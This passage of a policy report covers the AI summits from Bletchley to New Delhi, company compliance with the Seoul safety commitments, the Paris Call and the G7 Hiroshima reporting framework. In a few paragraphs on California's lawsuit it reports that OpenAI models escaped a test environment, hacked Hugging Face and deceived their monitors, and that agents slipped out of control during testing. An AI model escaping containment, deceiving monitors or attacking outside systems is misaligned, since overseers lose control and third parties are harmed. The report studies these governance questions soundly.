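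China could also read much of the New Delhi declaration in its own favour. It had signed at Bletchley and in Paris, and it has long promoted open-source models, help for developing countries and respect for national sovereignty, all of which appear in the declaration. Washington could therefore take the phrase "democratizing AI resources" to mean exporting American technology, while Beijing could take it to mean spreading Chinese open models.

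Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. It had rejected the Paris statement as unclear about governance and weak on national security, and by that standard the New Delhi text is worse. Perhaps Britain had changed its mind about what a summit declaration is for. Refusing would also have been awkward once the United States, China and nearly all of Europe had endorsed a text that imposed no obligations on them.

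### Did support widen as content thinned?

| Text | Risks named | Most concrete promise | Who agreed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation, bias and privacy | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks | 28 countries and the EU | None, apart from another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul, 2024 (declaration and ministerial statement) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Develop proposals on when a model's risk becomes severe | Ten countries and the EU for the leaders' text; 27 and the EU for the ministers' | Before the Paris summit |
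| Paris, 2025 | Threats to information integrity; digital divides and market concentration | Support a public interest platform and observatories on energy and work | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None; the text names four later meetings for follow-up |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None by name, apart from AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources | Take part in voluntary projects, if a country wishes | 90 countries, the EU and one UN fund | None |

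None of the four texts creates a legal duty. At first sight, the table supports the common complaint that more governments signed as the commitments became weaker. The number of countries signing rose from 28 to 90, and the last text has the least substance on safety.

But much of the rise is due to longer guest lists. Britain invited a small group of countries, and all of them agreed to the declaration. France had participants from more than 100 countries, so its 58 signatures are a lower rate of agreement than the 28 at Bletchley. Following the original 28 countries is a fairer test. Twenty-two of them signed in Paris, and 26 endorsed the New Delhi text, all except Nigeria and Turkey.

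The Paris statement was much weaker on frontier safety than the Seoul texts, yet the United States and the United Kingdom, which had led on the subject at Bletchley, did not sign it. The weaker safety language did not win over the United States because France had added other material that Washington disliked. India also removed that material, and the United States signed the New Delhi declaration. The topics a declaration covers seem to have mattered at least as much as how demanding it is.

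Thirty-nine countries signed in New Delhi but not in Paris, including the United States, Britain, Russia, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The African Union Commission and seven countries, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, had signed in Paris but are missing from the New Delhi list. Their absence does not necessarily mean they objected, but it fits poorly with the claim that the new agenda won over the developing world.

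The complaint is therefore correct about the move from Paris to New Delhi but not about the move before it, and two moves are too few to establish a rule.

### Was safety displaced, or was the agenda corrected?

One explanation is that other interests displaced safety. According to TIME, governments designed the summits to co-ordinate action against threats from advanced AI, but those in Paris and New Delhi worked partly as trade fairs. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. They write that the idea of a safety summit had "diluted over time", and describe each summit as a struggle between what the host wanted, what was politically possible and what the AI industry would accept.

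There was plenty of evidence for this at the New Delhi summit, where more than 300 exhibitors took part in the expo and companies announced voluntary pledges of their own. The headline of *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned a $200 billion investment boost alongside the declaration. India also won a Guinness World Record for collecting 250,946 pledges of responsible AI use from the public in 24 hours. Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as proof that the industry had approved the agenda.

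Her last point is slightly hasty, because a government can sign a text simply because it is harmless, even if industry didn't write it. But she is right that the declaration gives no new protection to anyone outside industry.

Supporters of the change thought the early summits had been too narrow. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed a move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world. DW reported that speakers at New Delhi repeatedly argued that countries should judge leadership in AI by what it does for people rather than by the power of their models. The Bletchley summit had little to offer countries with few doctors and little computing power, where affordable tools that work in local languages may well be more urgent than the behaviour of a model due next year.

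Ajey Lele and Meghna Pradhan (2026) of MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, made a more ambitious claim in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*: that the summits were moving from declarations and aspirations towards implementation. The declaration that followed only weakly supports this. Its signatories said they looked forward to "translating these aspirations into concrete actions", which leaves implementation for later.

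The corrected agenda was also supposed to pay more attention to the harms AI already causes, as the critics of Bletchley had asked. The Paris summit moved some way towards the critics' position, at least in its wording on human rights and work, but the New Delhi summit moved away from it again. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's complaint that governments in New Delhi made no concrete commitments on predictive policing, biometric surveillance or automated welfare decisions. The New Delhi declaration mentions workers mainly as people who need new skills.

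The Paris and New Delhi summits corrected the agenda towards access and development, which was worth doing, but not towards present harms. They could have added access without giving up safety, as the ministers at Seoul did when they covered low-power chips, retraining and pathogens in one statement. Poorer countries also have an interest in the safety of models that they import and cannot test themselves. The New Delhi text is better read as displacing safety than as correcting the agenda, although the International AI Safety Report still appeared before each summit and continued to cover safety outside the declarations.

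### Geneva 2027 and proposals for reform

Switzerland offered to host the fifth summit while the fourth was under way, and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The Geneva meeting will take place at the Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

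The Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The word "safe" is back among the official priorities, but both are still broad enough to cover almost anything that the previous four summits discussed. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also names Fabiola Gianotti as the government's delegate to carry out these aims. Gianotti is a physicist who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and her appointment suggests an interest in durable scientific co-operation.

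Switzerland's more distinctive aim for the summit series is to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance, as Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reported. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, has also called for a process that is "genuinely multi-stakeholder", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). This would include companies, scientists and civil society as well as governments.

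Switzerland expects the 2027 summit to cost about CHF 6 million and will accept sponsorship on condition that sponsors gain no undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. To save money, it will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, as Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported. Without leaders the summit will attract less attention and carry less political weight, but officials may have more time for the partnerships and joint roadmaps that the government hopes will outlast the event.

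Outsiders have begun to send in proposals for the 2027 Geneva summit. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, and the conference GenAI Zürich held an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026 and collected written submissions through an open call. Thomas Schneider, a senior BAKOM official, helped moderate the roundtable, and the organisers submitted their report to the Swiss government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) draws on 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. It identifies recurring themes and practical proposals, but states that it is not a representative survey. It also withholds contributors' names, so readers cannot tell whether an idea came from a ministry, a campaign group or an AI company.

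Other published proposals differ mainly over how binding commitments should be. Lele and Pradhan would keep mechanisms voluntary but make them accountable, make participation fairer for different groups, and base standards on shared principles. Amnesty argues that voluntary pledges and industry standards cannot replace enforceable rules that prevent abuses and give victims a remedy. The first proposal has a much better chance at a summit whose organizers hope to keep the United States involved.

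Summit hosts could introduce a small degree of accountability without new powers if each published a list of what earlier summits had promised and what had happened to each promise. In Paris, someone would then have had to explain what had happened to the Seoul proposals on severe risk. A list would also give those responsible for the New Delhi platforms a reason to set them up by 2027. Switzerland could start the practice on its own, but it would become stable only if the Emirates continued it in 2028.

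## What have AI companies promised at the summits, and have they kept their word?

Outside researchers keep a record of what companies promised at the summits and what they did afterward. Most of the record concerns the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, which 16 companies originally signed and four more have since joined. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework, also called a frontier safety policy, before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework describes which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

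Twelve of the 20 companies had published a policy by March 2025, and the number was still twelve in December. Some of the best-known signatories have also weakened their promise to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe enough, which was the promise that could hurt their business most.

### The eight clauses

Under the commitments, a company tests its models, decides in advance how much risk is too much, plans safeguards to stay below that level, and stops if the safeguards are not good enough. AGORA's copy of the text has eight clauses, and nearly all of them leave the important judgement to the company.

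| Clause | What each company promised | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company decides when tests during training are appropriate |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain them, and monitor how close a model is | The company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate" |
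| III | Explain how it will find and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights | No minimum level of protection |
| IV | Set out what it will do at a threshold, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below it | The company assesses the remaining risk |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this, and take international standards into account | No amount or target |
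| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company | No outside check |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and share more with trusted bodies such as its home government | It may withhold material that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its policy and whether it follows the policy | The words "if at all" let a company answer that they do not |

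Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, which is why security appears in clause III.

Most of the other clauses depend on the thresholds in clause II. The companies accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is probably the most demanding sentence in the text. A threshold such as "unacceptable risk" does not meet this requirement, because no test can show when a model has reached it. A better threshold would be a specified improvement in how well novices perform a set of dangerous laboratory tasks with a model's help.

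The companies also affirmed existing good practices. These include red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses), encouraging outsiders to report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated media, and reporting publicly what their models can and cannot do. Neither these practices nor clause VII has a deadline. If a company releases a model in March and publishes its safety results in May, critics can fairly call the report late, but they will struggle to show that the company broke a commitment.

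### Who published a policy, and when

Three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had detailed policies of this kind when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first compared them after the Seoul summit. By March 2025, METR (2025) was able to add nine more. The deadline probably helped, since the number of policies quadrupled within a year of Seoul and then stopped growing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, gives this position for December 2025:

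| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a frontier safety policy | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

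Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax were the four companies that joined late. So ten of the original 16 had kept their promise to publish, and the other six had published either nothing or something else.

All three Chinese signatories are in the last row, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. The same row includes a French, an American and an Emirati organisation, so the problem is not specific to China. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and some of these companies might argue that they build none and have nothing to report, but they could have said so in a one-page policy.

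Stricter counts give a worse result. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the 16 original signatories had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although METR lists policies from Meta and xAI. The two counts are compatible because METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project checked its contents.

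Companies had also been slow to keep an earlier promise. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

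### How independent raters scored the policies

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives the supporting passage, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company or a sceptical reader can dispute them individually.

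Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

These low percentages need careful interpretation. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They rated what companies had written, so a careless company with a long policy could outscore a careful one with a short policy. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement.

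Comparing the companies with each other avoids the first of these problems. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion, mostly by copying commitments they had already made, would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where combining the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which they could fix without a scientific breakthrough.

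Several of the study's findings bear directly on the Seoul clauses. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Such vague thresholds are hard to reconcile with the promise that it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed one. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. For loss of control, one of the two dangers the ministers singled out at Seoul, companies typically described research directions instead of safeguards.

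The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, grading companies' conduct and research as well as their policies. Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. According to Axios, they gave Anthropic a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. The reviewers relied mainly on public material and a company survey, which four of the nine companies did not answer.

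The institute has campaigned for years for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have been more generous. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, since their customers choose their own safety controls. The objection is reasonable for some safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral had no policy by the end of 2025. An openly released model arguably needs a threshold more than a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw it after release.

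Both ratings mostly measure how good a company's promises are. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) looks more closely at whether companies kept their promises, though it covers a different set, made to the American government in 2023. The 16 companies in the study scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so part of that low score may reflect missing evidence rather than weak security.

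Outsiders face the same difficulty with the Seoul commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own policies, and proposes that they hire independent reviewers to check. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, have promised to commission such reviews. This would go well beyond clause VIII, in which companies commit only to explaining what part outsiders play. The company would still choose and pay its reviewer, as companies do with financial auditors.

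### Anthropic and the promise to stop

Clause IV is the strongest commitment in the text, and Anthropic, which came first in both ratings of company policies, is a fair test case. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and that determined users can still get past its safeguards. Anthropic would keep the clause by not releasing the model, and by doing no further work on it until it had better safeguards. Outsiders could confirm this if Anthropic had published a measurable threshold beforehand and released the test results and its decision afterwards.

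The wording gives Anthropic several ways to go ahead anyway. Anthropic wrote the threshold, so it decides whether the help was serious enough to cross it. It also assesses the remaining risk itself and could judge that improved safeguards will be ready by launch.

A company can also rewrite its policy. Companies may change the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" if they publicly explain why, and the promise to stop is in paragraph IV. On a literal reading, a company could therefore drop the promise, publish its reasons and still claim to honour the Seoul commitments. Governments that welcomed the promise as a firm limit probably did not read it this way.

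Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The reasoning behind this condition is that if a relatively careful developer stops while its rivals are close behind, the rivals will build the dangerous model anyway, and the careful developer will lose its influence over how the industry handles it. This is a serious argument against stopping alone. But the condition also means that the promise doesn't apply in most of the situations where it would matter, because a company with a comfortable lead gives up little by waiting. If every leading developer reasons this way,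 none of them will stop, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

Stelling and colleagues had warned about this two months earlier. Several companies already measured the risk of their models relative to what competitors had released, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later accused Anthropic and three of its rivals of "moving the goalposts" on their promises to pause.

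Some revisions may still be improvements. A threshold that looked sensible in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that could never correct its policy would start with a very cautious one. But companies do not always publish a list of changes with the reasons for each, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a policy or weakens it. The Seoul text requires companies to give their reasons publicly, so weakening a policy silently is a clearer breach than doing so openly, as Anthropic did.

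### New Delhi and the Paris Call

At New Delhi in February 2026, the companies' promises, like the governments' declaration, moved away from severe risks. Companies offered to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve how they test models in different languages. These promises are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but they don't limit what a company may build.

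Severe risks returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting was separate from the summit series. Four months earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants agreed to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which contains three commitments.

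- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will concentrate on cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will also publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- **Responsibility.** Each participant takes on duties that fit its role. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to report the known risks of their models, help qualified outsiders evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
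- **Warnings.** Participants will strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. Governments also plan secure channels through which whistleblowers can report dangers without fear of retaliation.

The Paris Call is stronger than the Seoul text in one respect. Its signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). At Seoul, the companies set the standards themselves. The difference will matter only where a national authority has adopted rigorous standards, and the Paris Call does not oblige any government to do so.

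The two official English copies also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian copy omits it. The difference could be a clerical error, but verification is also what the Seoul commitments most lacked.

The first signatories included six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society and research organisations also signed, including SaferAI and LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio leads. The Call remains open to new signatories.

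Only five of the ten companies had signed at Seoul. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China stayed out, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon, xAI, Britain and Japan are also missing from the first list, even though the British and Japanese leaders attended. A common evaluation framework would cover only some of the most advanced models without Google, Meta and the two countries where companies build most of the strongest ones. Signing also does not guarantee that a company will keep its word. Mistral, one of the signatories, had promised a safety policy at Seoul but had not published one ten months after the deadline.

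CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared risk limits. Ministers had hoped to set such limits after Seoul. Without them, a common test may show that two models give equally good instructions for a cyber attack, yet one developer may release its model and the other may withhold its own, and both will have followed the Call. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that no international authority can order a developer to use the promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the Call has no sanctions or binding deadlines.

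A shared limit would have been much harder to agree on, and the companies might not have signed. Comparable published results could also make a limit easier to negotiate later, because governments would be discussing the same measurements. These are decent reasons to defend the Call as a first step, but governments and companies had already taken a first step at Seoul two and a half years earlier.

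### Promises and laws

Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments. Companies and governments agreed on the Seoul text six months after Bletchley, and nine more companies wrote policies within a year. No international treaty on AI has come close to that speed.

The promises also gave legislators a starting point. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes as the first American law regulating frontier developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including for models that they use only internally. By then a dozen companies had shown that this was possible, so they could not easily call the requirement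 unworkable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories for such frameworks. The voluntary policies probably helped, though one veto and one successful law cannot prove that they were decisive.

Companies have been best at keeping the promises that demanded little of them. Publishing a document takes a large company little effort, and more than half the signatories did it. Measurable thresholds, internal auditors and a binding promise to stop would all restrict what a company can do, and companies left these parts vague, left them out or later weakened them. Competition makes this worse, since companies that keep a demanding promise lose ground to those that don't. Anthropic's revision is a particularly clear case because Anthropic had some of the strongest commitments to begin with.

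SB 53 partly addresses this problem by setting fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, so a promise that was voluntary when written now carries a penalty. The fine is small for the biggest developers. In 2026, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). What counts as a violation is also legally unclear, as Stelling and colleagues note. If a framework commits a company only to "consider" a pause, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had not considered one.

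A safety promise can also have legal consequences under general law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He argues that the company's public promises about safety and security were deceptive because it was developing and testing models that deceived their monitors and attacked outside systems, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

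The claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from that conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the deception claim succeeds, companies will have a strong reason to keep their public safety promises accurate, either by behaving better or by promising less.

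SB 53 creates the same incentive to write a vague framework, because a vague one is harder to violate than a precise one. Legislators could weaken that incentive by specifying some of the content themselves instead of enforcing whatever each company writes. They could start by requiring the independent compliance reviews that Anthropic and G42 have already promised.

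## How does the G7 Hiroshima AI Process work, and what has it shown?

By May 2026, 25 organisations had published answers to the OECD's questionnaire on how they follow the G7's code of conduct. The answers show a fair amount about how companies organise their safety work but much less about how well it works, because few include figures and nobody checks them.

### From Hiroshima to a code of conduct

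G7 leaders started the process in one paragraph of their Hiroshima summit communiqué (Cabinet Office of Japan, *Ｇ７広島サミット*, 2023). They told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI and hold discussions by the end of the year, with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The topics they suggested were governance, intellectual property (including copyright), transparency, foreign information manipulation (including disinformation) and responsible use.

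This list did not include weapons, cyber attacks or models that copy themselves, but the code that the leaders issued five months later covers all three. They were probably added because worry about frontier models had grown quickly in the meantime and the Bletchley summit was opening two days after the code came out.

The leaders also accepted that G7 members would regulate AI in different ways. They aimed for "interoperability", meaning a company should be able to use much of the same work to comply with several countries' rules.

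On 1 December 2023, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed the results as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. The first of its four parts is an OECD report on generative AI, which OECD staff drafted in July and August. According to an earlier statement by G7 ministers, the report identified the members' main concerns, including disinformation, privacy, fairness and security.

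The second part is a set of guiding principles. The October version had eleven, written for developers. In December, ministers extended them, where relevant, to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use.

The third part is the code of conduct, which repeats the eleven principles almost word for word as "actions" and explains what developers should do under each. The fourth is co-operation on projects. For example, the OECD, the Global Partnership and UNESCO supported a competition to find and test ways of countering disinformation.

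The ministers called this "the first successful international framework" of its kind. It was too early to call it successful, because the code was a month old and they had not yet worked out how to tell whether anyone followed it.

### The eleven actions

The full title of the G7's code is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The last column of this table lists the sections of the OECD's original questionnaire that cover each action.

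| Action | What the organisation should do | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent testing | 1, 2, 6 |
| 2 | Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them | 2, 4 |
| 3 | Publish what each important new system can and cannot do, and what people should not use it for | 3 |
| 4 | Share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and the public | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
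| 5 | Adopt and publish policies for managing risk, and train staff to follow them | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Protect model weights, data and servers against hackers and dishonest employees | 1, 2 |
| 7 | Help users identify AI-generated content | 5, 6 |
| 8 | Give priority to research and investment that reduce risks | 6 |
| 9 | Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education | 7 |
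| 10 | Help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 11 | Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property | 2, 3, 4 |

Action 1 is the most detailed. Developers should test at several points, especially before release, and keep records that let them trace their data and decisions. When testing, they should pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". The ministers' list at Seoul seven months later did not include cyber attacks.

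The code is weaker on how much risk is acceptable. It says organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it does not define "substantial". It also does not require developers to set a risk threshold in advance, which the companies at Seoul promised to do.

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model is very good at finding unknown flaws in other companies' software. Under the code, it should devote attention to this risk "as appropriate". The code adds that such capabilities can also help defenders and might be appropriate to include. Either releasing the model or withholding it would be compatible with the code.

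The G7 governments called on organisations to follow the code while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. They also promised to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations carried out the code's actions, and this promise led to the reporting framework.

### Italy and the 2024 pilot

Most of the work on the reporting framework took place under Italy's G7 presidency in 2024. Ministers meeting in Trento that March asked the OECD to find tools to monitor the code, according to CAIDP. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups, then tested it from 9 July to 6 September.

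Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in the pilot, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September. It then planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, shorten the text where they overlapped, and build an online form.

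The pilot's feedback came from organisations that had filled in the form. They could tell the OECD whether the questions were clear and how long they took to answer, but they were less able to judge whether a customer or a government official would learn anything useful from the results. The usefulness of the results turned out to be the more serious problem after the framework opened in February 2025.

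### From questionnaire to published report

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) works. The study is a joint project of two American policy organisations, Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

An organisation can report if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation. The definition of "advanced AI" covers nearly any system that turns inputs into predictions, content or decisions. The first reporters, listed in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, therefore ranged from Google and OpenAI to Fayston Preparatory School.

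The organisation then answers the 39 questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which has seven sections. The first two cover how the organisation finds, tests for and manages risks, including security and data. The next two cover what it publishes about its systems and who inside the organisation is responsible for managing risks and incidents. The last three cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

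Only one of the 39 questions has a yes-or-no box. The others are open-ended with no page limit, and each organisation decides whether to write about one model or all its work. Several questions cover more than one topic. For example, one covers the metrics an organisation uses to evaluate risk, the channels for reporting flaws, and rewards for people who report them. An organisation can answer one part at length and skip the other two.

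At the end, the organisation ticks a box confirming that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name, and warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. OECD analysts then look for patterns across the reports. Organisations can submit at any time, and the OECD encourages them to update their reports every year.

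None of these steps includes checking whether the answers are true. The form has no separate place for evidence and does not require an auditor's signature, and the framework sets no penalty for a false answer. A seriously misleading report could still lead to a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, but somebody outside the process would first have to discover that it was misleading.

The questionnaire is also less specific than the code it is used to monitor. The original version has no question on biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or self-copying models, although the code names all three. It also has no question on what would make a company refuse to release a model. Frontier developers can bring up these subjects when they describe how they classify risks, but a developer could complete the form without saying whether it had ever tested whether its model could help someone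 make a pathogen.

### What the first reports contained

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round in spring 2025. The total reached 24 by late November and 25 by May 2026. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade press, called this a modest result for a project backed by the main G7 economies.

Participation was uneven across countries and sizes of organisation. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. No British, French or Italian organisation had reported, although all three governments had helped to write the code. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised on the framework's design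 submitted a report.

The OECD published its main analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covers 20 organisations, according to its abstract. The OECD's current web page for the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number as 25, but this seems to be the later total for the first round.

According to the OECD's summary of the analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations usually combined measurements with expert judgement to assess risk. Many used red-teaming, and many used AI tools to help with testing. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger companies focused more on risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones mostly looked at the sectors they served. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* had found the same difference in the first 19 reports.

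Companies that sell to the public often published documents on what their models can do, while those that sell to other businesses mostly gave such information privately through contracts. A person whose bank buys an AI system to assess loans may therefore find out less about that system than about a free chatbot. Companies were also inconsistent in disclosing where their training data came from, and only some large firms had made much progress on technical tools for marking AI-generated content.

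The reports support a more limited conclusion than the OECD (2025) drew in its press release, because twenty volunteers had described their own practices only once. The press release said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and its headline referred to "growing transparency efforts". Without an earlier round for comparison, the reports could not show growth, and they contained no information on companies that had not taken part.

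Several participants said that preparing a report had helped their technical, legal and executive staff communicate and work out who was responsible for what. This is one of the more believable findings because participants can observe the effect directly. The benefit also gives a company some reason to report even if few outsiders read the result.

### What a reader can learn from two answers

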